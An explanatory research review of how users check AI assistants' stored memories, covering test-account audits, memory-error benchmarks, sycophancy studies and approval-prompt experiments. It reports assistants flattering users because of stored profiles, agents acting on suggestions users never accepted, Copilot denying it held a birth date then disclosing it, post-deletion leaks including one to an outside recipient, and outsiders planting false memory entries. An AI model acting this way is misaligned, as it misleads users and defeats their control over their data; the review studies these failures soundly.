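In a five-day study, 36 people each used MemoAnalyzer, a ChatGPT-style memory page and a manual clipboard for everyday tasks. They revised their information more often with MemoAnalyzer than with the memory page, and took about 30 seconds to manage privacy instead of 24. At the end, GPT-4o could infer about 22% fewer private facts from their chats and memories with MemoAnalyzer than with the memory page, and about 5% fewer than with the clipboard.

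The study measured participants' behaviour as well as their satisfaction, but not whether their decisions were correct. The number of private facts would also fall if people deleted useful details they would have preferred to keep. Participants mostly changed what MemoAnalyzer had highlighted, so they might easily overlook a problem it missed. Because it highlighted sensitive information, it would have done little to help anyone find a mistake that looked harmless.

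*Semantic Commit* instead studies what to do when new information conflicts with old memories. Its experiment compared the prototype with ChatGPT's Canvas, a document editor, to find out which controls people used most and whether compulsory review added to their workload. Those questions are about effort and preference rather than accuracy. In one task, participants managed memories about an imaginary user, so they could spot contradictions but had no personal knowledge of which version was true. Of the eight participants who had used AI memory before, four actively added, edited or deleted entries. That is a much higher rate than among the 40 interviewees, but eight people who volunteered for a study of AI tools are unlikely to be typical.

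Asking permission each time a memory is about to be used would let users judge it in context. But when the memory is sensitive, the request can be intrusive, because asking "May I mention your breakup?" already brings up the breakup. An expiry date avoids this problem. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough for a companion to remember a passing mood, if it had to remember it at all. A standing rule could delete such notes when they expire, without user review.

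### The missing test with false memories

No published experiment appears to have added false entries to people's stored memories and counted how many they caught, so there is no direct answer to the central question of whether people approve entries without checking them. Researchers know something about whether people find the memory page, how many changes they make and which design they prefer, but not how well they tell wrong entries from right ones.

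The closest thing to a planted entry was an attention check in the MemoSync experiment. One of the memories that participants had to rate was really an instruction to choose a particular answer, so anyone who rated entries without reading them would fail. At least 132 of the 136 recruits passed this check after all four sessions. So nearly everyone can notice a very odd entry when they are paid to rate the whole list. A false but plausible preference would be much harder to spot, and people at home can skip the list.

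A proper test of how well people catch errors could use participants' own files. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes a tool that shows people inferences drawn from their real ChatGPT histories. The researchers recorded how people reacted and what control they wanted over each inference. They didn't measure how many errors people caught, but a similar tool could do this by mixing false entries with true ones.

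Suppose each participant sees 15 true entries and five false ones. A participant who deletes four false entries and one true one is reviewing well. Someone who deletes one false entry and three true ones makes almost as many deletions but removes 20% of each kind, which is no better than chance. The false entries would need to range from an obviously wrong home town to a subtly wrong preference. Half of the participants should not be told to check the entries, because only that group would show how many errors people catch unprompted.

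## Audits with test accounts: whether the memory page and the delete button are complete

Researchers can test whether a memory page is complete, and whether deletion works, without using anyone's private chats. They open a new account, tell the assistant some invented facts, read the memory page and see what the assistant can repeat.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used test accounts to audit ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of the facts it had kept. Two days after the auditors deleted its chats and memories, ChatGPT still gave the planted fact in answer to about a quarter of direct questions. Claude and Gemini did much better on deletion, but Gemini showed the auditors no stored memories.

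### How the audit worked

The auditors invented two personas and gave each 83 attributes, including a home address, a diet, an income, a medical history and a record of drug use.

The auditors gave each persona unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely. If an assistant says that a persona's favourite food is pizza, it may have guessed, because many people like pizza. It is much less likely to guess that a young adult has a particular rare chronic illness. The auditors had a language model propose rare but plausible details, and used an older model, GPT-2, to check that they were hard to predict. They also registered each account with details that differed from the persona's.

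This works less well for attributes with few possible values, because an assistant that guesses someone is single, for example, will often be right. Jarin and colleagues don't describe asking the same questions on an account that had never received the facts, which would have shown how often guesses succeed. But some details ChatGPT repeated were too specific to be likely guesses, such as a history of ulcerative colitis or the approval of an H-1B work visa.

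For the main test, the auditors followed these steps:

1. Software typed each persona's side of about 13 conversations on everyday tasks, such as writing emails or planning finances. The facts came up along the way, and the persona never asked the assistant to remember anything, so any resulting memories were system-initiated.
2. The auditors deleted the chats, aiming to leave only what the assistant had stored separately.
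3. They recorded what the memory page showed, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?") and then asked about each attribute by name.
4. They deleted the stored memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

They also tried indirect requests, such as a task that required the fact. Altogether they ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the planted values and was right on 99% of a sample of 500 that two people had also labelled.

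### What the page showed and what the assistant could repeat

The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found after ordinary conversations, once the chats were gone. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Jarin and colleagues published.

| | On the memory page | General question | Questions by name | Any of the three | Share of that total on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
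| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 49% |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 81% |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 65% |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 0% |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 0% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the 83 attributes, but ChatGPT had stored at least 80.7%. Claude's page showed 25.3% of them, and Claude had stored at least 31.3%.

Jarin and colleagues summarise the gap as about 20% on average, measured in percentage points of all 83 attributes. On average, questions by name turned up 21.2 points more than the page did, or about 18 more attributes per product. Across the five products, the pages showed 86 of the 203 attributes that the three methods found. That is 42%, far below the 80% that a reader might infer from a 20% gap.

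Claude's memory page was missing five of the 26 attributes that the three methods found together. The published gap is still zero, because the same subtraction uses only the page and the questions by name, which each turned up 21 attributes.

Asking the chatbot a general question about what it remembered was a poor substitute for the memory page. ChatGPT listed fewer attributes than its page displayed, and Claude listed only five. OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and the auditors based the wording of their question on that kind of company advice. Ellis, writing about Gemini, also found that this method was inconsistent and didn't always reveal how much the chatbot had remembered.

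Asking about one attribute at a time worked better, but the auditors knew which attributes to ask about. A user can ask whether ChatGPT remembers an illness they once mentioned, but is unlikely to ask whether it has wrongly concluded that they dislike detail, because they have no reason to suspect such a note exists. The audit looked only for facts the personas had disclosed, so it can't show how many false conclusions the pages left out.

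Some of the missing facts were sensitive. In one example, ChatGPT's page had no entry about a persona's drug use, but ChatGPT disclosed it when asked. ChatGPT kept every planted attribute about finances and life events, and 91% of those about health. Claude kept the least overall, but also kept all the financial attributes.

Text pasted into a chat can add to memory without the user intending it. On a second set of accounts, where the facts were in pasted text, four of the five products stored more than they had from ordinary conversation. ChatGPT's memory page still showed only slightly more than half of the total.

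### Where ChatGPT's missing facts may have been

Chat-history memory is the most likely explanation for much of ChatGPT's gap. The auditors' accounts had the older list of saved memories, which doesn't include what ChatGPT remembers from chat history.

The auditors tried to rule this out by deleting the chats first, but conclusions drawn from a chat may outlast it for a while. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete information remembered from past chats after a user turns that feature off, and it doesn't give a separate limit for users who delete the chats instead. The result therefore fits the two kinds of memory that OpenAI describes and doesn't prove that ChatGPT keeps a third, secret file. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to correct an error, because the page doesn't show the fact in either case.

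Claude's results need a different caution because Anthropic replaced Claude's memory summary on 10 July 2026, and Jarin and colleagues don't report which tests came before the change. In any earlier tests, deleting the chats could have emptied part of the summary before the auditors looked at the page, so Claude's low total may not reflect how much it normally stores. The 81% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the list that Claude users see today.

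### Why Gemini showed nothing

The page of saved information that Google had documented would have been empty in the main test even if it worked, because it was for facts that users chose to save and the personas never asked Gemini to save anything. The finding that Gemini showed nothing is therefore consistent with Google's documentation.

The auditors' free accounts could plausibly have had Gemini's chat-history memory, which 9to5Google reported had begun to reach free users that February. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, from April, said that this memory was on by default in the UK, as in Canada, and explained how to turn it off. To see the material the memory drew on, it directed users to their conversations rather than to a list of what Gemini had learned. The auditors looked for the "manage memory" option described in Google's instructions, but their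 accounts didn't have it. As late as October, Oberoi and AssembleDebug described asking Gemini as the easiest way to check what a user had told it to remember.

The zero was therefore probably accurate for those accounts in the summer of 2026, but Google has since introduced its Memory summary. According to Keverenge, users can open the summary only if both Memory and "Keep Activity" are on. Ellis says it shows, on one page, everything Gemini has stored, but her example was a fact she had explicitly asked Gemini to remember, which is the easiest kind for a summary to include. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit's comparison using the new page.

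### Leakage after deletion

After deleting both the stored memories and the chats, the auditors measured how often the assistants still gave the planted facts. The table covers the accounts used for ordinary conversations.

| | Direct questions, chats deleted | Direct questions, chats and memories deleted | Indirect requests, chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
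| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Deleting ChatGPT's saved memories reduced how often it repeated personal details by only about a quarter. It still repeated a persona's estrangement from their parents, a history of harassment and drug use. Deleting Copilot's memories made almost no difference.

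These percentages count answers, while the earlier table counts attributes that came up at least once. In the earlier test, questions by name drew 59 of the 83 attributes out of ChatGPT at some point, although only 35% of its answers contained the fact. ChatGPT can evidently have access to a fact and still fail to give it. If an assistant gives a surviving fact in only one answer out of three, a user who checks a deletion by asking "Do you remember where I work?" once will miss it two times out of three. Copilot told the auditors that it didn't have a persona's birth date, then disclosed the date when asked indirectly.

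Claude's true rate may be zero, rather than the 0.6% measured. If the auditors asked about all 83 attributes three times for each persona, as their design implies, 0.6% is three answers out of 498. GPT-4.1 mislabelled about 1% of the answers in the sample that people checked, so those three could easily be mistakes. Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five products leaked after deletion. For Claude, the better evidence comes from the accounts with pasted text, where it gave the fact in 5.0% of answers to direct questions, compared with 7.9% for Gemini and 28.3% for ChatGPT.

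A low rate could also mean that an assistant has the fact but declines to give it. Gemini cited privacy or safety rules more often than the others when the auditors made indirect requests. But it gave the planted fact in answer to about 10% of direct questions before the final deletion and none afterwards, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain the drop.

Even if an audit found that an assistant never repeated deleted information, this would not show that every trace of it was gone. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested deletion in Gemma 3, a model that researchers can run and inspect themselves. Ramesh recorded which parts of the model's working memory came from each exchange, then excluded those parts when a user asked for a deletion. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when it was simply told to forget. But a statistical attack could still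 distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. One reason is that the exchange may already have influenced the parts of memory that remained. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may not work this way, but written notes could have a similar problem. If an assistant wrongly records that someone is a beginner and then writes a second note based on the first, deleting the first leaves the second in place.

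### Whether 48 hours was long enough

The auditors waited two days after deletion to allow for the delays that the companies warn about, and ChatGPT still repeated facts. But OpenAI allows up to 30 days for the permanent removal of deleted chats, so this result doesn't establish that ChatGPT would repeat the facts after a month.

OpenAI's 30-day limits don't fully excuse the leakage, though, because OpenAI can keep a copy without letting ChatGPT use it in answers. If ChatGPT can still use a fact in an answer, the deletion hasn't yet worked from the user's point of view.

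Gemini's results suggest that the time since deletion matters. Because the option to delete memories was missing, the auditors relied on the same chat deletion they had used for the previous test. Gemini's rate on direct questions still fell from 10.3% to zero, and this may be because Google's systems needed longer to process the deletion. ChatGPT's 26.7% might also have fallen after a longer wait, which a repeat test on day 31 would check.

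The questioning may have raised some of the rates. Each time an assistant gave a planted fact in a new chat, that chat could have become a source for later answers. Jarin and colleagues don't describe clearing these chats between questions. If they didn't clear them, one surviving fact could have produced several leaks.

Copilot's figures are another reason not to treat the exact percentages as fixed. After deletion, it still gave the planted fact in 23.8% of answers to direct questions on accounts with ordinary conversations, but in only 1.9% on accounts with pasted text, even though it had stored more on those accounts before deletion. Microsoft may have changed the product between the tests, or the deletion may have taken effect faster the second time.

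### How far the results apply to other accounts

The audit used only free accounts. Paying ChatGPT users have had a fuller version of chat-history memory, so their memory page could leave out more. It also didn't test the memory summary that is replacing the old list, and OpenAI doesn't say how many details that summary omits.

The test also used only two personas. The 83 attributes came up in about 13 conversations, and ChatGPT may have saved or lost those from the same conversation together, so they provide less evidence than 83 separate tests would. Few people tell a chatbot their passport number, credit score and surgical history within a handful of chats, so the 80.7% is a poor estimate of how much ChatGPT keeps from a typical user's conversations. The share of stored facts that appeared on the page is more likely to apply to other users, although it too could be quite different for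 someone who mostly asks for recipes.

Indirect requests sometimes drew out facts that direct questions had missed. Jarin and colleagues didn't count these facts as stored, so the totals for stored memory are minimums in this respect, and the memory pages would be less complete than the table suggests.

There is little other evidence. The surviving chats described in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* can't explain ChatGPT's leakage, because the auditors had also deleted the conversations. Gemini's near-zero result is consistent with Ellis's informal test with her two cats. No second audit appears to have compared the memory pages with what the assistants can repeat, and no regulator appears to have published a decision on whether such a page is complete.

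Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing rights of access and deletion to assistants' memories. Companies would then have to show users everything about them that can influence later answers, and make sure deleted information no longer comes up. They cite the ICO's warning in draft guidance that erasing personal data from a trained model may require retraining it, though this shouldn't be an obstacle for notes stored outside the model.

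### What a careful user can still do

The memory page in the auditors' ChatGPT account listed only about half of what ChatGPT could repeat. Even a user who read every entry and judged each one correctly would have missed the rest.

Facts that a user can't review may still affect what an assistant does. In a further test, the auditors connected Gemini to an email account and left its chats and memories in place. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared at least once in emails to an outside recipient, even though the persona hadn't mentioned them in that conversation. These included a home address and details of a miscarriage. Gemini had no page where the persona could have found those facts beforehand.

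Users have to notice such a fact in an answer before they can tell the assistant it is wrong or delete the chats that might have produced it. Their only other option is to turn memory off, which removes the useful notes along with the wrong ones. ChatGPT may then take up to 30 days to remove what it learned from past chats.

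## Benchmarks of memory errors: which mistakes a user could recognise

A user who reads the whole memory page can still correct only the errors they recognise. Researchers study these errors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known right answers. They invent a user, write that person's past conversations or stored notes, and check what an AI system stores or how it answers. An invented user can't review anything, so the last column of this table is a judgement rather than a measurement.

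| Kind of error | Example | Could the user spot it from the entry alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "Is allergic to peanuts", after a question about a friend's allergy | Almost always |
| Outdated fact | "Is staying in Singapore", a month after the trip | Usually, if they reread the page after things change |
| Assistant's suggestion recorded as the user's decision | "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks", after the user ignored the suggestion | Sometimes, but it sounds like something they might have said |
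| Doubtful inference about character | "Gets anxious easily", after one remark | Hard to say, because there is no plain fact to compare it with |
| True entry that distorts later answers | "Prefers short, simple answers" | No, because nothing in the entry is wrong |

### Old facts and suggestions that nobody accepted

Some outdated facts are obvious from the answers they produce. In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California asks for takeaway open tonight, and ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore. An outdated preference is harder to notice. *EvoMemState* (2026) describes someone who used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer the beach and is now recovering from a knee injury. The memory "enjoys hiking" may not look wrong to that person, but it could lead an assistant to recommend a hiking holiday.

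The audiobook entry comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, which has the best figures on suggestions that are recorded as decisions. An assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities, and the user then asked when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory system for AI agents, stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks anyway. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four language models tested followed the supposed preference without checking.

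The researchers wrote 160 scenarios around ten invented people. Each scenario had several versions, which differed mainly in how the user reacted to a proposal. In one the user accepted it, in another they changed the subject, and in a third they accepted it but revised it in a later session. The researchers then replayed months of these conversations to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Each agent ran on two models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The researchers used a language model to audit what each agent had stored.

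| Agent and model | Ignored proposals it stored | Share of those recorded as confirmed | Old version kept after the user revised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 27% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 47% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 0% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 1% |

The figures of 86% to 100% cover only the proposals that the agents stored. Of all ignored proposals, between 19% and 63% ended up in memory as confirmed (the product of the first two columns). With Qwen, switching memory on made Hermes carry out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, and OpenJarvis 11 points more often.

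These results are for Hermes and OpenJarvis, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may handle suggestions differently. The researchers also had Hermes review its memory after every session, which gave it many chances to store something. But assistants have plenty of opportunities to make this mistake. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted only 7% of the assistant's proposals about how to proceed and ignored 24%. They went along with another 41% without saying yes, and in those cases even a person might struggle to say what the user had agreed to.

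Hermes's outdated entries are a particular problem for user review because the user had already told the agent about the change. Someone who has corrected an assistant in conversation has little reason to check a settings page for the old version.

Some entries record what the user agreed to but omit its limits. In one scenario, the user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only". OpenJarvis preserved such limits in 4% to 11% of the limited arrangements it stored, and Hermes in 59% to 73%. A user skimming "prefers video for calls" might remember agreeing to something similar and leave the entry unchanged.

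Software could make these errors easier to recognise. The researchers built an add-on, Grounding Layer, that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and which words show this. When they added it to agents using LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% of the relevant cases with Qwen and from 30% to 9% with DeepSeek. They designed it to restrain agents, not to help people review memories, but a user who saw a label such as "suggested by the assistant, no reply" would know which entries to check.

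### Inferences about character

In Cahyono's experiment, GPT-6 Luna wrote the note about anxiety. The rest of the note was advice to use gentle, reassuring language. Two people who had made the same remark could reasonably disagree about whether the note describes them fairly.

Such descriptions can make answers worse even when they contain no instruction. Cahyono gave five models a memory that described the user as anxious and "not good with numbers" but did not request short answers. Three of the models omitted critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than when given the same number of irrelevant notes.

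Assistants are unlikely to correct their own mistakes. In *The Personalization Mirage*, the models most capable of building a profile almost never revised their earlier inferences. There is some evidence that people act on inferences they see. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* cites earlier research on the pages where Google and Facebook list people's inferred advertising interests. Users were often surprised by what they found, and they used the pages to think about their profiles or change them. However, users can reject an inferred interest such as "interested in golf" much more easily than an inferred trait such as "gets anxious easily".

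### True entries that distort answers

Most entries in the donated ChatGPT records restated what users had said, so true entries could do more harm than false ones. In Cahyono's experiment, a parent with a stored preference for short answers asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recommended the train in two sentences and didn't mention any advantage of flying.

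This was one of 20 questions on which the right choice depended on the user's own priorities. When memory held only the basic facts, the five models almost never chose for the user without explaining the trade-off (0% to 3% of answers). When memory included the preference for short answers, Gemini did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15%, GLM-5.3 Flash in 10% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The parent would have to connect one-sided travel advice to a line about answer length to find the cause.

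A careful user might qualify the entry by asking for short answers unless brevity would put safety or money at risk. Cahyono gave the models a similar sentence as a standing instruction, in a harder test where the user was also described as anxious and asked for a simple answer. The models became much better at disclosing that they had left something out, but they still left out most of what they had omitted before. For instance, the share of Gemini's answers missing a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%.

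A change to the software worked better. The model first listed what the user had to know, without seeing the user's profile, and then wrote a simple answer that included those points. Gemini's share fell to 44%, and DeepSeek's fell from 47% to 19%. This is a more promising remedy than review for errors of this kind because the user doesn't have to find anything.

It is less clear how much harm the omissions do. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each answer. The share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23% regardless of what was in memory. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, and a person worried about a power cut may not be able to.

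True entries can also cause errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which an assistant applies one user's preference to somebody else or to a decision that several people share. Deleting the preference would prevent this, but the user would lose its benefits in other situations.

### Whether stored profiles make assistants more agreeable

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter a user when it shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each, to a chatbot set up for the study. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

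The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority judgment of three human raters about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with memory profile (percentage points) | Change with full conversations (percentage points) |
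|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If so, deleting entries would achieve less than the table suggests.

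*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test at Meta, with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim, and the researchers recorded beforehand whether agreeing with it would be justified, so that models were not penalised for agreeing with users who were right. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

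A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user's message. The effect shrank to about 4 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the message.

Pulipaka and colleagues' much higher figure of 97% is partly due to their scoring, which counted a case as a failure if any of three answers deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity. Under that rule, a model that deferred at random half the time would fail 88% of cases (1 − 0.5³). Memory still caused many of the failures, since switching it off reduced them substantially.

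Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figure of 7 points is the best estimate of the average effect, because their questions were the most varied and they excluded justified agreement. However, the models they tested responded very differently, and they did not test any company's own memory system. OpenAI similarly reported in *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025), its review of a ChatGPT update that had become too agreeable, that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

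There is less evidence on accuracy. MemSyco-Bench describes cases where a remembered detail about the user changed a factual conclusion, and some of the inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test concerned factual claims. Neither result shows how often memory would cause a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question.

### Whether a user would delete a flattering entry

A stored memory such as "has excellent instincts about investing" is the sort of entry a user most needs to remove. In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, stored beliefs about money produced the highest average failure rate of any subject, at 99%. But the user may be pleased by the entry and see nothing to correct.

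No experiment appears to have tested whether people delete flattering entries. The closest evidence is about which answers people prefer. OpenAI trained the update it reviewed partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and concluded that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this tendency in three large collections of human choices. People preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating. People's general preference for agreement therefore seems mild.

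In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the gap in favour of the more validating answer rose to 23.4 points when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, a situation that resembles a flattering memory. In Community Alignment, where researchers recruited people from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less validating answer. A user alone with their memory page is probably more like a Chatbot Arena voter.

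The users who most need to delete a memory that stops an assistant arguing may be the least likely to do so, because they don't want it to argue. When models had no user profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages that showed a lot.

Most users would probably keep a flattering entry unless it was absurd. Researchers could test this by planting false entries, half of them flattering.

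### Entries planted by outsiders

Outsiders have also planted false entries in assistants' memories. Cahyono cites Rehberger's 2024 demonstration on ChatGPT and a February 2026 report by Microsoft of attempts outside the laboratory. In Cahyono's tests, two of the five models stored a planted preference as the user's own every time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did, so companies can prevent at least some of these attacks. A planted entry can look like any other preference. Users might recognise it as something they never said, but someone who likes short answers could easily overlook a planted preference for them. Cahyono recommends storing each memory's source with it, which would give users something better to check than the wording.

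### Why a list of stored memories doesn't show which ones matter

Unlike ChatGPT's original memory, systems that draw on years of conversations usually have to select what looks relevant, a step called retrieval. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write the effect of a memory in such a system as a product:

U(m | q, c) = P(m ∈ R | q, c) × U_R(m | q, c)

Here m is the memory, q is the user's question, c is the context and R is the set of memories the software retrieves. The first term on the right is the chance that the software retrieves m, and the second is how much m changes the quality of the answer when the model can read m. For example, if the software retrieves a false note for one question in 50 and the note spoils half of those answers, it spoils one answer in 100 overall.

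On LongMemEval, a benchmark with histories of about 490 turns, the software never retrieved 54% of the memories needed for a correct answer. The figure was 67% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations spread over several sessions. Behnam and Wang also tested Mem0, a memory system already in use. When Mem0 missed a memory needed for the answer, it had typically ranked that memory about 139th out of 291.

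A user can therefore have an accurate page and still get a bad answer. The former hiker's page might list the love of hiking, the newer preference for beaches and the knee injury. But if the software retrieves only the hiking entry, the assistant may suggest a mountain trail. The user couldn't fix this by correcting the page, because every entry is already right.

A user may also spend time deleting an entry that the software would never have retrieved, then see no change in the answers and wonder whether the deletion worked. A page that marked how often the assistant had used each entry would help people decide which to check first. ChatGPT's Sources label gives some of this information, one answer at a time. Neither helps with facts that the page leaves out, and in the audit with test accounts, ChatGPT's page left out about half of the facts.

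Retrieving fewer memories can prevent some errors but cause others. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that gave the model only the notes most similar to the question. At its strictest setting, the filter cut the share of cases in which notes affected answers on unrelated subjects from 50% to zero, but raised the share in which the model failed to make full use of a helpful note from 20% to 97%.

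### What OpenAI's own scores measure

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT can use what it has learned about people. One test requires it to recall a fact, such as which camera a user owns. Another checks whether it follows preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. A third test uses questions whose correct answers change over time.

OpenAI compared three versions of memory for paying users: the saved notes of 2024, the same notes with an early form of dreaming in 2025, and the new system in 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of the scores. The 2025 preference score comes from Aesop Academy (2026), and the 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026). These two sites are less established, so their figures are less certain.

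| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large. The rise in the last row matters most for user review, because users have fewer old facts to find if ChatGPT updates them itself. ChatGPT still failed about a quarter of the questions that depended on the date.

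None of these scores is an error rate for stored memories, because a wrong answer could mean that ChatGPT had stored nothing, had stored something false, or had the right information and didn't use it. The user would need to do something different in each case. OpenAI's announcement also gives no results on whether a correction lasts or whether users can recognise the remaining mistakes.

The scores also don't show whether ChatGPT uses memory when it shouldn't. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of somewhat older models, how well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how well it resisted harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro failed to make full use of helpful memories in 4% of cases, but it deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in all 200 cases designed to test this. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of helpful memories more often, in 23% of cases, but deferred less often,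 in 59%. Better recall could make an uncorrected mistake more harmful, because the assistant would use it more reliably.

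## Approval prompts and privacy settings in other software: evidence on rubber-stamping

No one has published a test with false entries in people's stored memories, so the best evidence on rubber-stamping comes from other settings. Researchers have studied users who approve the actions of AI agents, users who repeatedly see the same security warning, and users who open a page of data that a company holds about them. The agent studies are the most useful because researchers planted errors in some of them.

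In their more cautious settings, coding agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%, from which Anthropic concluded that many users were probably clicking by reflex.

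### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether Anthropic is right. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic points out, and a careful user would approve those too. Suppose an assistant asks a user to approve 100 memory entries, four of which are wrong.

| What the user does | Entries approved | Wrong entries rejected | Right entries rejected |
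|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them all and catches three errors | 97 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 96 |
| Rejects three at random | 97 | Usually 0 of 4 | Usually 3 of 96 |
| Reads nothing | 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 96 |

The careful reader and the person rejecting at random have the same approval rate. In general:

approval rate = 1 − [e × h + (1 − e) × f]

Here e is the share of entries that are wrong, h is the share of wrong entries the user rejects, and f is the share of correct entries the user rejects. When e is small, h barely affects the approval rate. In this example, a user who never rejects a correct entry approves 96% of entries if they catch every error and 100% if they catch none.

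Researchers can measure h and f separately by planting errors. The two rates are about equal for someone who rubber-stamps, whatever their approval rate.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a command or take some other single action. So they don't approve everything they are shown. But plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject a decent plan to get a better one.

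### What people catch when researchers plant errors

To test whether people catch planted errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

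This is the strongest evidence of rubber-stamping in any of these studies, though Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, then 13.6% reflects some attention and 5% reflects almost none. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own work. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how badly people did, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with its checker.

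People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised an imaginary assistant that took 18 actions during a day of email, travel and shopping. The user's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing on social media that the user was travelling, went beyond those goals.

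One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so they were about ten times as likely to block an action that went too far as a required one. Their overall approval rate works out at about 73%.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, each written in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their whole task. More than a third of the actions were wrong, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Someone reviewing a memory file would probably come across errors much less often.

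Yan's study also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants agreed. Yan counted this as a mistake because the task hadn't called for it, but many people might welcome the call. With that action excluded, participants blocked about 68% of the actions that went beyond the task. A test of how people review memories would face the same problem, since only the user can say whether a memory such as "prefers blunt feedback" is false.

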